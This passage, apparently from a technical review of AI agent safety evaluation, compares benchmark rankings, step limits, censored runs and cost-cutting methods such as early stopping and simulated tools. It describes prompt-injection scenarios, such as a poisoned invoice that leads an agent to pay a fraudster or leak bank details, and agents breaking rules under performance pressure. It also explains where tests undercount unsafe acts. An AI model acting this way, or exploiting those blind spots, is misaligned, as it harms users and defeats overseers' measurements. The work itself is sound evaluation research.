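When a run stops at the limit, the judge has to assess an incomplete record, which can be harder than assessing a complete one. *HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested models as judges on stored records of agent runs averaging 24.0 steps. These runs involve no attacker, so any danger comes from the agent's own mistakes, such as sending private notes to the wrong person.

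The main score is the average of the F1 for safe records and the F1 for unsafe ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. On complete records, the best model was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which scored 80.34, while people scored 91.04. The researchers then cut each unsafe record immediately after its first risky action and mixed these with partial records of safe behaviour. The best score fell to 64.43, from GPT-5.5, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 64.35. The general-purpose models tended to answer "safe".

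The size of the drop is approximate, because about three quarters of the complete records were unsafe but only half of the partial ones. *HINTBench* also measures only how well models judge records, so it cannot show whether agents act less safely as runs get longer. Its results still matter for live tests that use a model judge, because the judge may miss a risky action taken just before the limit, and the test would then record too low an unsafe rate.

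### Choosing a limit and reporting the runs that reach it

A tester can choose a limit by first running a pilot with a much higher one. At each step, the tester records how many runs have become unsafe, how many have finished safely, how many the agent has ended by refusing or asking for help, and how many are still going. The following table uses invented results for 100 runs:

| Step | Unsafe so far | Finished safely | Ended by the agent | Still running |
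|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 34 | 5 | 60 |
| 30 | 4 | 66 | 8 | 22 |
| 50 | 5 | 78 | 9 | 8 |
| 80 | 5 | 84 | 10 | 1 |

The tester would plot the numbers of unsafe and finished runs against the number of steps and look for the point where both curves level off. Here the number of unsafe runs stops rising by step 50 and few runs finish after that, so 50 is a reasonable limit for this model on these tasks. With a limit of 10, the tester would find one unsafe run and leave 60 unresolved. Counting those 60 as safe would give the model a 99% safe rate, mostly because the runs were too short.

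One pilot can show the results for every shorter limit, provided the agent does not know when the run will end. But results that seem to have levelled off can start to rise again at a higher limit. If the scaffold first summarises the history at step 60, a pilot that stops at step 50 won't show any effect of the summary. The right limit also depends on the model, since newer models make more use of a large budget. AISI is developing a similar check for tests of ability, called "minimum informative budgets", to establish whether a model has stopped reaching harder tasks as its budget grows.

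Statisticians call a run that reaches the limit *censored*. The tester knows that nothing unsafe happened before the limit but not what would have happened afterwards. In the table, the eventual unsafe rate could be anywhere from 5% to 13% given the results at step 50, and from 1% to 61% given those at step 10. A clear report would therefore state that 5% of runs were unsafe within 50 steps and another 8% were still going at that point.

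In Bouke's review, 79 of the 102 evaluations did not separate runs that used up their budget from runs that failed. *LPS-Bench* excludes runs that break down for technical reasons, unless the agent has already done something unsafe. An interrupted run can then count as unsafe but never as safe, which lowers the reported safe rate. Counting runs that reach the limit as safe raises it.

Simple counts are enough when every run has the same step limit. If runs stop at different points, for example because some crash, the tester has to estimate the risk at each step from only the runs still going. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) uses this method to estimate the chance that an agent makes a claim at each of 20 steps, where making a claim ends the run. It treats agents that never made a claim as censored at step 20.

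A safety test also has to account for runs that finish safely, because a finished run can no longer go wrong. Bouke recommends the Aalen–Johansen estimator, which multiplies the share of runs still going at each step by the estimated chance of an unsafe act at that step, then adds up the results.

These estimates are reliable only if the reason for stopping a run is unrelated to how risky the run was becoming. A limit on tokens or money can violate that condition because it stops the agents with the longest histories first, and those may be the most likely to forget a rule. Software that ends a run early based on a predicted outcome creates the same problem.

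## Whether cheap and expensive tests rank models alike

A short or simple test can get the unsafe rate wrong and still rank models in the right order. Suppose a company is choosing among four models for its payment assistant. If a single-call test understates every model's unsafe rate by about the same factor, the company will still pick the safest one. But it would need the actual rate to decide whether that model is safe enough, or to estimate how many wrong payments to expect in a year.

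### How to measure agreement between rankings

*Spearman's rank correlation*, written *ρ*, compares two rankings of the same models. For *n* models without ties,

*ρ* = 1 − 6·Σ*d*²/(*n*(*n*² − 1))

where *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. The result is 1 if the two orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and close to 0 on average if they are unrelated.

The four models shown earlier from OASIS, Ma and colleagues' benchmark of harmful tasks, give a small example of how the two kinds of test differ in what they measure. A test limited to the start of each run would rank the models by how often they refused before doing anything. The full runs also show how many of the harmful steps each model carried out.

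| Model | Refused before starting | Rank | Harmful steps carried out | Rank | *d*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 72.3% | 1 | 24.2% | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.9% | 2 | 55.7% | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-5 | 19.2% | 3 | 13.7% | 1 | 4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 15.2% | 4 | 78.9% | 4 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 6, so *ρ* = 1 − 36/60 = 0.4. Qwen3-32B is last in both rankings, but GPT-5, which did the least harm, does not rank first by early refusals. Four models are far too few to estimate how well the two measures agree in general.

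Some studies use *Kendall's tau* (*τ*), the share of model pairs that appear in the same order in both rankings minus the share that appear in opposite orders. Here four of the six pairs agree and two do not, so *τ* is 0.33. Kendall's tau is often closer to zero than *ρ* for the same data, so the two are not interchangeable.

*Kendall's W* covers more than two rankings at once. Add up each model's ranks across *m* tests, and let *S* be the sum of the squared differences between these totals and their average. Without ties,

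*W* = 12·*S*/(*m*²(*n*³ − *n*))

The four models rank in the same order by total refusals as by harmful steps. With the refusal ranking added as a third, the rank totals are 5, 8, 5 and 12, *S* is 33 and *W* is 0.73. *W* is 1 if all the rankings are identical and cannot fall below 0. For *m* unrelated rankings it averages 1/*m*, so with four tests *W* would average 0.25 by chance.

### One set of models on three forms of test

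Wang and colleagues ran four benchmarks on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025 by nine developers. Three of the benchmarks covered most of the models. R-Judge uses stored records, InjecAgent uses fixed prefixes, and AgentHarm uses live runs. Eighteen models have scores on all three, and the five below show how much the results can differ. Every score runs from 0 to 1, and higher is safer.

| Model | R-Judge: safe records recognized | InjecAgent: attacks resisted | AgentHarm: harmful work not completed |
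|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.89 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.40 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| o3-mini | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.42 |
| Mistral Large | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.24 |

Of the 18 models, Llama-3.1-8B is the safest on AgentHarm and the worst at recognizing safe records in R-Judge. Its AgentHarm score may reflect limited ability more than caution, because the benchmark counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe. On InjecAgent, the model gave valid answers to only 116 of 300 items.

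Across all the models available for each pair of tests, the rank correlation is +0.30 between R-Judge and InjecAgent, +0.02 between R-Judge and AgentHarm, and −0.33 between InjecAgent and AgentHarm. A company worried about users who ask for harmful work would learn little from R-Judge or InjecAgent, the two cheaper tests.

The R-Judge column uses *specificity*, the share of safe records that a model labels as safe, because F1 can favor a model that always answers "unsafe". Specificity has the opposite weakness, since a model that always answers "safe" scores 1. The choice of score can matter as much as the choice of test. For example, Wang and colleagues compared R-Judge with a test of whether models blackmail people or leak information in fictional scenarios. After they adjusted for general knowledge, the same model answers gave a correlation of +0.41 with specificity and −0.46 with recall,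 the share of unsafe records that a model labels as unsafe.

#### A trade-off that disappeared

Across 18 models, Wang and colleagues found almost no correlation (+0.02) between R-Judge specificity and AgentHarm safety. With only their first seven models, the correlation had been −0.64, which suggested that models better at recognizing safe conduct were more likely to help with harm.

Small groups of models often produce such patterns by chance. Even when two tests are unrelated, *ρ* varies between groups of models with a standard deviation of 1/√(*n* − 1), which is 0.41 for seven models and 0.24 for 18. When Wang and colleagues drew random sets of seven from their 18 models, a quarter of the sets had a correlation of at least 0.5, either positive or negative. The correlation across all 18 models is also uncertain, ranging from −0.22 to +0.39 when one developer at a time is left out.

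The disagreement is probably not due to having too few test items. When the researchers split each benchmark's items into random halves, the two halves ranked the models almost identically, with average correlations of 0.93 for AgentHarm, 0.95 for InjecAgent and 0.98 for R-Judge specificity. This suggests that each benchmark is consistent but measures something different from the others. But the researchers ran each model on each benchmark only once, so the study cannot show how much the rankings would change in a second run.

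### A cheap test that tracked a live one

The clearest agreement in the study was between AgentHarm and StrongREJECT, which uses jailbreaks to make forbidden requests and needs one response to each. To adjust for knowledge and reasoning, as measured by MMLU and GPQA, Wang and colleagues converted all the scores to ranks, removed the part of each safety ranking that the knowledge ranking predicted, and correlated what remained. The correlation across 19 models was +0.72.

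The same adjusted comparison gave +0.21 for InjecAgent and StrongREJECT, and −0.11 for R-Judge specificity and StrongREJECT. The live test therefore agreed with StrongREJECT much better than either of the other cheap tests did. AgentHarm and StrongREJECT both measure whether a model helps with a harmful request, while InjecAgent tests whether a model obeys planted instructions and R-Judge tests how well it judges another agent's conduct. In these results, agreement between tests depended more on whether they measured the same risk than on whether they used the same format.

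How strongly the two tests agree is uncertain. Models from the same developer tend to resemble each other, so the researchers recalculated the correlation many times with different selections of developers. The 95% interval runs from +0.17, which would be almost useless for choosing a model, to +0.97. Two other models had StrongREJECT scores but no usable AgentHarm result. Whatever AgentHarm scores the researchers assumed for them, the correlation stayed between +0.46 and +0.78, but under some assumptions the 95% interval included zero. Both tests also use OpenAI models as judges, although switching AgentHarm to a Gemini judge lowered the correlation only from +0.72 to +0.67.

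The cheap test also had to be hard enough to tell the models apart. With a single jailbreak, 11 of 22 models refused every request, and the correlation with AgentHarm was +0.50. The correlation rose to +0.72 when the researchers averaged scores from three jailbreaks, which left no model with a perfect score.

StrongREJECT saves only about 70 calls per model in this case. It took 150, while the 44 AgentHarm tasks would take about 220 at five calls each, the number in the run described earlier. Its main advantage is that it needs no tools or environment. The saving would be much larger if a single-call test could replace a 50-step misuse test, but a result from AgentHarm's short tasks is weak evidence that it could.

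### Twelve newer models on four benchmarks

Li, Fung and colleagues tested more recent models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They used 50 AgentHarm tasks, 50 AgentDojo attacks in each of five settings, and 50 InjecAgent cases with a stronger version of the attack. They also used ODCV-Bench, which has 40 scenarios where an agent can reach a performance target by breaking legal or ethical rules. In one version the agent is instructed to reach the target, and in the other it is only pressured to.

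Eleven of the 12 models completed all four benchmarks, and their rankings had a *W* of 0.10 (*p* = 0.94), meaning that unrelated rankings would agree at least this well 94% of the time. Li, Fung and colleagues conclude that the choice of benchmark can reverse a safety verdict. Grok 4.20, for example, had the highest unsafe rate on AgentHarm (74%) and ODCV-Bench (67%) but the lowest on AgentDojo (40%).

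One weakness in the evidence for this conclusion is that ten of the 11 models tie on InjecAgent with an attack success rate of zero, so the test hardly ranks them. Recalculating *W* from the published scores with a correction for ties gives about 0.19, still below the 0.25 expected by chance.

The AgentDojo scores are a more serious problem. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro have a 100% attack success rate on AgentDojo and 0% on InjecAgent, although both benchmarks test prompt injection. Li, Fung and colleagues explain that highly capable agents follow all instructions, including planted ones, and point out that the AgentDojo rankings are consistent across settings. But the rankings would be just as consistent if someone had recorded the score backwards, so that 100% meant every attack had failed. Correcting that error would raise *W* from 0.10 to about 0.56, which unrelated rankings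 would reach less than 2% of the time. The published figures are not enough to tell whether this happened, so *W* = 0.10 is poor evidence of disagreement until someone has checked the AgentDojo column.

Between AgentDojo's banking, Slack, travel and office settings, *τ* ranges from 0.76 to 0.92, regardless of whether higher scores mean safer or less safe models. Tests with different tasks can therefore rank models very similarly when the risk, the format and the judge stay the same.

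### More realistic environments

Li, Fung and colleagues also claim that tests in more realistic environments find higher rates of unsafe behavior. Their main example is OpenAgentSafety, which found unsafe behavior in 50–86% of the tasks where a safety problem could arise, even with harmless requests. By contrast, ToolEmu, which has no real tools, reported a failure rate of 23.9%. They suggest that agents can look safe in simpler environments because the agents lack the ability to do harm.

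Comparing the ToolEmu and OpenAgentSafety figures does not isolate the effect of realism, because the two benchmarks also have different tasks, models and judges. The ToolEmu figure is for the safest agent in that study, while the OpenAgentSafety figure is a range across models. Realism can also lower the measured unsafe rate, as when agents in OpenAgentSafety could not log in and never reached the dangerous step. Even if a more realistic environment raised every model's unsafe rate, the ranking could stay the same.

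#### A world that keeps moving

*RT-SAFE* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models in two ways on the same 36 routes through a simulated city, where agents had to avoid pedestrians, vehicles and hazards and obey traffic rules. In the paused version, the world stopped while the model chose an action, whereas people and vehicles kept moving in the real-time version.

The agents reached their destination in 91.3% of paused runs and 94.1% of real-time runs. But *safe success* (arriving without a collision, hazard or traffic violation) fell from 19.8% to 0.7%, or from about 57 of the 288 runs to two. Collisions rose from 3.3 to 40.7 per run, and about 84% of the real-time collisions happened while the agent was waiting for the model's output.

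The ranking also changed. Inkling had the fewest collisions in the paused world, while Claude Fable 5.1 had the fewest in real time. Grok 4.6 went from relatively few collisions to the most. Average response time alone accounts for 78% of the variation in real-time collisions between the eight models. When Xu and colleagues raised the models' reasoning effort, collisions during the agents' own actions fell slightly, from 6.4 to 5.9 per run, but total collisions rose from 40.7 to 62.0 because the models took longer to answer.

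Both versions are live runs, so the experiment cannot show what a single-call test would have missed. Their instructions also differed, with the real-time version encouraging shorter moves. The result matters most for agents in settings that change within seconds. Pausing the world makes much less difference to the realism of a payment assistant's test, because an invoice stays the same while the assistant processes it.

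#### The same scenarios in two separately built environments

The AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea tested whether a live test gives the same result when another team rebuilds the environment. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Baek, Noh and colleagues gave three unnamed models 12 routine office and service tasks in which they could expose private data without any attacker. Each institute wrote six of the tasks, and both ran all 12 ten times per model. They shared the safety criteria and the judge model but built their own tools and scaffolds. The table shows the share of applicable safety criteria that each model met.

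| Scenarios | Environment | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's six | Singapore's | 85.2% | 100% | 86.9% |
| Singapore's six | Korea's | 87.7% | 99.6% | 82.4% |
| Korea's six | Singapore's | 86.9% | 92.7% | 84.6% |
| Korea's six | Korea's | 83.8% | 91.2% | 80.2% |

(For Model A on Singapore's scenarios in Singapore's environment, the published table gives 80.0%, but its own count of 242 criteria met out of 284 gives 85.2%.)

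Model B was the safest in every row, so a team choosing the safest model would have picked it in either environment. Models A and C swapped places on Singapore's scenarios, where the gap between them was small. Two unrelated rankings of three models would agree on the safest one a third of the time, so these results are modest evidence that live rankings are reproducible.

The ranking by ability changed more. On Korea's scenarios, Model B completed the most of the task correctly in Singapore's environment, and Model A did in Korea's. Model C got further in Singapore's environment. In Korea's, 19.1% of its safety criteria on those scenarios did not apply, often because it had not reached the relevant step, compared with 2.5% in Singapore's. The institutes also handled long runs differently. Singapore excluded 17 of its 180 runs of the Korean scenarios because they had reached the limit, and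 Korea excluded none. Rebuilding an environment can therefore change which parts of the test a model faces, even when the written scenarios are the same.

### New prompts in the same format

The rankings from two single-call tests can be as unrelated as those from R-Judge and AgentHarm. *SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) compared a leaderboard built on fixed prompts with results on newly generated prompts. A model wrote the safety prompts from documented incidents involving AI. The researchers kept the prompts that best separated one group of models, then used other models for the final comparison.

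The fixed and new safety tests gave almost unrelated rankings (*τ* = −0.02). Among the 14 models in the main results, Qwen3.5-27B rose from 14th to third, and GPT-4o fell from sixth to 12th.

Deniz and colleagues traced most of the disagreement to the way the leaderboard combined its tests. Seven of the nine safety tests measured whether a model refused harmful requests. The other two checked whether its output contained harmful language, and these tended to rank the models in the opposite order. When the researchers averaged only the seven refusal tests, *τ* rose to 0.67, with an interval from 0.48 to 0.84.

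They argue that mixing different kinds of test is a general problem with safety leaderboards, but their check on a second leaderboard, HELM Safety, supports this less clearly. Across ten models, the agreement between HELM's overall average and the new prompts was 0.60, slightly higher than the 0.51 for its refusal tests alone.

The new prompts also separated the models more widely than the fixed tests did. The gap between the best and worst model was 47.7 percentage points on the new prompts and 14.1 on the fixed tests. When nearly every model scores above 90%, a few items can decide the order. Part of the wider gap comes from the selection method, which favored prompts that models disagreed about. Even so, three separate runs of the whole process ranked the models very similarly, with an average *τ* of about 0.93.

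### Whether the number of calls is to blame

R-Judge and InjecAgent, the cheap tests that agreed least with AgentHarm, differ from it in the risk tested, the judge and the format. Any of these differences could explain the disagreement, so these studies don't establish that single-call tests cannot rank agents. The other comparisons in the table change fewer things at once.

| Comparison | What differs | Agreement |
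|---|---|---|
| R-Judge and AgentHarm | Risk, format and judge | *ρ* = +0.02 |
| InjecAgent and AgentHarm | Risk, format and judge | *ρ* = −0.33 |
| InjecAgent and StrongREJECT | Risk and judge, with a similar number of calls | *ρ* = +0.21, adjusted for knowledge |
| StrongREJECT and AgentHarm | Format and judge | *ρ* = +0.72, adjusted for knowledge |
| Four AgentDojo settings | Tasks only | *τ* = 0.76 to 0.92 |
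| Fixed and new refusal prompts | Prompts and judge | *τ* = 0.67 |
| Paused and real-time navigation | Timing and instructions | Order changed |
| Singapore's and Korea's environments | Tools and scaffold | Same safest model |

Tests that measure the same risk rank models most alike, and tests that measure different risks rank them least alike. The difference between single-call tests and long runs cannot fully explain the disagreement, because InjecAgent and StrongREJECT agree only weakly even though neither needs a long run. But only one pair in the table, StrongREJECT and AgentHarm, compares a single-call test with a live test of the same risk, which is too little evidence to generalize to every kind of risk.

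Prompt injection would be the natural second case, because InjecAgent tests it with fixed prefixes and AgentDojo with live runs. But neither the study by Wang and colleagues nor the one by Li, Fung and colleagues gives a usable comparison. The first had AgentDojo results for only five models, and nearly all the models tested in the second tied at zero on InjecAgent.

Some studies from earlier sections kept the scenarios the same, and their results are mixed. In OASIS, early refusals ranked the four models differently from the full runs. In BLINDSPOT, the test of workplace rules by Asif and colleagues, the five models ranked the same after one turn as after the full run, apart from a tie at 0%. That agreement is partly a result of the scoring, because a run that is unsafe after one turn still counts as unsafe at the end. Wicaksono and colleagues found that the order of two models reversed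 between plain requests and fixed prefixes, but they did not add live runs.

### An experiment that would isolate the format

To find out how much the format matters, a researcher would run the same models on the same scenarios in three forms. For the poisoned invoice, these could be:

- **Single call:** the model receives the user's request and the invoice text in one message and must say what it would pay and to whom.
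- **Fixed prefix:** the model receives a history in which it has already opened the invoice, along with the payment tool, and must choose the next action.
- **Live run:** the model receives only the request and the tools and must find the invoice itself.

In all three, the judge should look for an attempt to pay the fraudster, whether or not the payment goes through, so that an agent that tries and fails is not counted as safe. The researcher should also record how often each model opens the invoice in the live run, because a model that never opens it would otherwise appear to have resisted the attack.

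The fixed prefixes should come in two sets, one with the same histories for every model and one with histories from each model's own live runs. If only the second set reproduces the ranking from live runs, the models differ mainly in the situations their earlier actions lead to. If both sets reproduce it but the single-call test does not, the history or the tools affect the choice. If neither set does, the danger probably arises in steps the prefixes left out.

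The live test also needs a second full set of runs, because a cheap test cannot be expected to match the live ranking better than a repeat of the live test does. If the two live rankings correlate at only 0.75, a cheap test that correlates with the live ranking at 0.70 matches it almost as well as another round of live runs.

The experiment should cover several risks, since a result for planted instructions may not hold for misuse or excess authority. It should also include at least 18 models, the number Wang and colleagues compared, because the results from their first seven were misleading.

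The model calls would cost under $3,000 in total, less than a tenth of what HAL's runs cost. This assumes that 20 models each face 100 scenarios at the prices in the worked example, with 30-step live runs and prefixes that stop just before the last step. The single calls would cost about $41, each set of prefixes about $280, and two sets of cached live runs about $2,250 together. Building 100 working environments and checking that all three forms present the same decision would probably cost far more.

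## Ways to make live runs cheaper, and what each gives up

Live runs account for most of the model fees in that experiment, as they do in most plans for testing agents. A tester can reduce the bill by running fewer tasks, stopping runs early, simulating the tools, or reusing existing runs. Nearly all the published savings come from tests of ability, where the aim is usually to rank agents. A safety test often has to estimate a rate or catch something that happens once in a hundred runs, and a shortcut that preserves the ranking can still get the rate wrong or miss the rare event.

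### Fewer tasks

Researchers first learned to shrink benchmarks on single-call suites. In *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)*, Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues (2023) studied HELM, Stanford's suite of language-model tests. Using the results of 37 models on HELM's core tests, which contain about 65,000 examples, they checked how much the ranking changed with only a random subset of the examples. The ranking hardly changed with a tenth of them, and the models still fell into the same small groups with a four-hundredth.

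Their algorithm, Flash-HELM, saves money by testing weak models on small samples. It first estimates a new model's rank from a sample of 20. If the model is clearly far from the top, even allowing for the small sample's error, testing stops. Otherwise the sample grows to 50, 200, 1,000 and finally the full set. On seven models not used in its design, Flash-HELM gave ranks close to those of the full suite with up to 200 times less computation.

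One reason so little was lost is that HELM's ranking of closely matched models was already unreliable. Perlitz and colleagues found that models ranked next to each other often swapped places even with every example included, and that the full suite could not reliably identify the best model.

*tinyBenchmarks* (2024) also predicts a model's full score on MMLU, a set of 14,000 exam-style questions, using only 100 of them, with an average error of about two percentage points. It uses *item response theory*, a method from educational testing that estimates each question's difficulty together with each test-taker's ability.

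Agent suites shrink much less, by a factor of 2 to 3.5 according to Hugging Face. Many have only 50 to 300 tasks, too few for a hundredfold cut. Success on one task also only weakly predicts success on another. Across the eight agent benchmarks that Ndzomga studied, the average correlation between agents' results on two tasks ranged from 0.03 to 0.30. An agent's results also depend on its scaffold, so tasks chosen using old scaffolds have to work for new ones too.

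#### Keeping the tasks of middling difficulty

Ndzomga keeps only the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier attempts passed. A task that every agent passes, or that every agent fails, cannot distinguish between two agents. If an agent passes a task with probability *p*, the variance of the result is *p*(1 − *p*). In a simple version of item response theory, the same expression measures how much the result reveals about the agent's ability. It peaks at 0.25 when *p* is 50%, is still 0.21 at 30% and 70%, and falls to about 0.01 at 1%.

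The filter removed between 44% and 70% of the tasks in each of seven benchmarks. If all tasks cost the same, that cuts the cost of a test by a factor of 1.8 to 3.3, a slightly smaller saving than Hugging Face's figure. For the six benchmarks with cost data, the median bill for testing one agent would fall from about $723 to $276. The filter does not work on every benchmark. In SciCode, only four of the 65 tasks had a middling pass rate, and Ndzomga left that benchmark out of the main results.

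The shortened benchmarks ranked agents much as the full ones did, with an average rank correlation of 0.94 and a minimum of 0.87. Random subsets of the same size sometimes did nearly as well, but the worst one had a correlation of 0.54.

Predicting the agents' full scores was harder. The usual measure is

*R*² = 1 − Σ(*y* − *ŷ*)²/Σ(*y* − *ȳ*)²

where *y* is an agent's true score, *ŷ* is the predicted score and *ȳ* is the average score. Perfect prediction gives 1, and giving every agent the average score gives 0. When Ndzomga held out one agent at a time, *R*² was 0.90. When a random fifth of the agents was held out, it fell to 0.54, while the rank correlation stayed at 0.90. Both results use whichever selection method did best on each benchmark, so they are somewhat flattering. On the other hand, a fifth of the agents was only three to eight on most of the benchmarks, and *R*² is unstable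 for such small groups.

A test on unfamiliar scaffolds supports the same conclusion. *R*² averaged 0.65 and dropped below zero on Online Mind2Web, even though the rank correlation on that benchmark stayed above 0.90. Ndzomga advises against using the filter for claims about absolute ability.

#### What the filter would do to a safety test

A company deciding whether to release a payment assistant needs to know its overall unsafe rate. Suppose a suite has 100 scenarios. Agents act unsafely 2% of the time in 50 of them, 50% of the time in 40, and 90% of the time in the other 10, for an overall unsafe rate of 30%. The filter keeps only the 40 scenarios with a 50% unsafe rate, so the filtered test gives 50%. If a new model acts unsafely in 10% of runs instead of 2% on the 50 safest scenarios, the overall rate rises to 34%, but the filtered test still gives 50%.

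Filtering scenarios by failure rate may remove the worst failures. Agents took unsanctioned actions in only 8% of the runs of AISI's cybersecurity challenge, so a filter with a floor of 30% would have removed that challenge from the suite. The expression *p*(1 − *p*) does not account for severity, so an agent that attacks a real company counts the same as one that sends a rude email. As models get safer, more scenarios will fall below 30%, until a safety suite has as few middling tasks as SciCode.

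A random sample is better for estimating the unsafe rate, because on average it has the same rate as the full suite. Testers can also keep every scenario with severe consequences, whatever its past failure rate, and report those results separately. Dropping whole categories is risky, because a missing category in a safety suite could be a whole type of risk. Perlitz and colleagues found that removing entire groups of tests from HELM made its rankings far less reliable than removing examples from each group did.

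They also found that when a test combines several ingredients, sampling the combinations is better than running them all. Instead of running all 629 of AgentDojo's original pairs, a tester could run 97 that cover every user task and every attacker goal at least once. HELM's results make this reasonable to try, but they cannot show how closely the sample's attack success rate would match that of the full set.

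### Shorter runs

EarlyEval, by Shi and colleagues, keeps all the tasks but cuts runs short. After each step, software summarises the run so far, including the agent's actions, any errors and whether the agent keeps repeating itself. One statistical model uses this summary to estimate the chance that the agent will complete the task, and another uses it to estimate the chance that the agent will fail. If either estimate passes a set threshold, the software stops the run and records the predicted result.

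In one 45-step run, for example, an agent made its only change to the source code at step 23, and that change was the correct fix. It spent the remaining 22 steps testing. An observer who knew the correct answer could have stopped the run after step 23 and recorded the same result.

Shi and colleagues trained the predictors on more than 21,000 finished runs from three benchmarks and tested them on agents left out of the training data. For Terminal-Bench, they also tested leaving out every run with a given model or every run with a given scaffold.

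| Benchmark | Threshold | Steps saved | Input tokens saved | Average error in an agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.95 | 26.0% | 32.7% | 1.1 points |
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.75 | 63.4% | 81.5% | 4.1 points |
| Toolathlon | 0.90 | 23.0% | 44.1% | 0.9 points |
| Terminal-Bench, unfamiliar model | 0.90 | 25.4% | 42.7% | 2.1 points |
| Terminal-Bench, unfamiliar scaffold | 0.85 | 17.7% | 29.2% | 2.0 points |

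At the recommended thresholds, which exclude the 0.75 row, the rankings correlated at 0.96 to 0.99 with those from full runs. Stopping a run early saves a larger share of input tokens than of steps because the last steps carry the longest history. Prompt caching reduces the share of money saved. Stopping the worked example's 50-step run at step 25 saves 71% of its cost without caching and 61% with it.

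#### When the harm comes after the halt

EarlyEval predicts whether an agent will complete its task, not whether it will do harm. Suppose the payment assistant pays the correct invoice at step 12, and the software records a success and stops the run. If the assistant would have emailed the company's bank details to the fraudster at step 15, the test misses the leak.

Stopping runs that seem bound to fail may be worse, because it could remove much of the behavior a safety tester wants to see. An agent may break rules because it cannot complete its task, as the message board set up by OpenAI's agents suggests. On Toolathlon and Terminal-Bench, most of the savings come from stopping runs that are predicted to fail.

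A tester could instead train the software to predict harm, but the usual measures of accuracy would be misleading. If a model acts unsafely in 2% of runs, a predictor that stops every run at the first step and records "safe" is right 98% of the time. Its estimate of the unsafe rate, 0%, is off by only two percentage points, about the error that Shi and colleagues accept for success rates, yet it finds no unsafe runs. Training a useful predictor would take many examples of harm, which are scarce for models that seem safe.

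Early stopping needs no prediction if the tester only wants the share of runs with at least one unsafe act, because each run can end as soon as the judge confirms one. This saves little on a safe model, and the tester won't learn whether the agent would have gone further or undone the damage.

Shi and colleagues recommend EarlyEval for repeated tests during development and full runs for published scores. EarlyEval needs finished runs on the same benchmark, so it cannot be used on a new one.

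### Simulated tools

ToolEmu, which Ruan and colleagues released in 2023, uses GPT-4 to simulate tools, so the tests don't need working ones. When the agent calls a banking tool, for example, GPT-4 writes a plausible response from the bank. The benchmark covers 311 tools and 144 test cases.

Li, Fung and colleagues put the time needed at about 15 minutes, compared with about eight hours for a real sandbox. They do not separate the time for building the sandbox from the time for running the test. A tester can reuse a sandbox for hundreds of runs, so if most of the eight hours went into building it, the advantage shrinks with every run.

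Simulation may not save on model fees either, because each tool call now needs its own model call. Suppose the simulator in the worked example reads the same history as the agent, at the same prices, and writes the 500 tokens that each tool returns. Over a cached 50-step run, the simulator would cost $1.38, more than the $1.13 for the agent. A cheaper model would reduce the bill but might give less realistic responses.

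Human reviewers judged that 68.8% of the failures ToolEmu found were realistic. If the same share applied to the safest agent's failure rate of 23.9%, its realistic failure rate would be about 16%. The other 31.2% is the share of reported failures that were unrealistic, though Li, Fung and colleagues call it a false positive rate. It doesn't measure how often the simulator made safe behavior look unsafe, or how many real dangers it missed.

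#### Measuring how good the simulation is

A more recent paper, *EnvSimBench* (2026), tests the simulator itself. A language model is given the current state of an environment and an agent's action, and must predict the new state and the tool's response. The paper argues that earlier work on simulated tools neither defined fidelity as something to measure nor compared models on it.

*MCP-Persona* (2026), a test of agents that use personal applications, replaces the model with ordinary code. The researchers checked the code against 50 recorded interactions, half successful and half failed, with 14 tools from Lark, a workplace app. Before each comparison, they restored the state from before the real call so that the simulator would not fail merely because a user's record was missing. A simpler simulator, built from the tools' documentation alone, returned generic error messages where the real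 server gave specific codes.

Details like these could affect a safety result. "Permission denied" indicates a limit, but an agent that receives "request failed" may try again without any sign that it has reached one. However, 50 interactions are fewer than four per tool, and *MCP-Persona* measures ability rather than safety. Even a perfect match on individual responses would be indirect evidence about safety. A direct check would run the same agents through the same scenarios with real and simulated tools, then compare how often they act unsafely.

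Souly, Kirk and colleagues built an imitation of Claude Code, and models struggled to tell its ordinary coding transcripts from real ones. This comes closer to a fidelity check for safety tests, but it doesn't show whether agents would act unsafely as often in the imitation as in the real Claude Code.

*ForesightSafety-SAGE* acknowledges that its simulations cannot fully reproduce ambiguous situations, unreliable tools or the conflict between finishing a task and respecting safety rules. It proposes first adding uncertainty and tool failures to the simulator, then running selected scenarios in test versions of real applications. The last step would be to move them to closely monitored real work, with a person approving any action that could have serious consequences.

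Simulation lets testers create rare events on demand. For example, they can make a simulated payment service take the money and then report an error, and see whether the agent pays twice. The result shows how the agent handles that situation but not how often it would arise.

### Reused runs

A tester can make many fixed-prefix items from one finished run by cutting it at any step where the agent did something unsafe or could have. In the worked example, testing a new model on an item cut at step 30 costs a quarter as much as a new cached run of the same length, but the new model might never have reached that point on its own.

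#### Branching from a saved state

An agent can choose its next action from a transcript alone, but continuing the run requires a working environment in the state it was in at that step. The tester must therefore save the files, databases and accounts as well as the transcript. Several continuations can then start from that step without the tester paying for the earlier steps again.

In the worked example, 20 separate cached runs of 50 steps cost $22.60. Running the first 40 steps once and the last ten steps 20 times costs $6.91, a saving of 69%. This assumes the saved text is still in the cache when the continuations start.

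The 20 continuations are worth less than 20 separate runs, however, because they all share a beginning. Suppose the tester saves *m* randomly chosen states and runs *k* continuations from each. The variance of the estimated unsafe rate is

*B*/*m* + *W*/(*m*·*k*)

where *B* is the variance in the true unsafe rate between states, and *W* is the average variance of a single continuation's result within a state. More continuations reduce only the second term.

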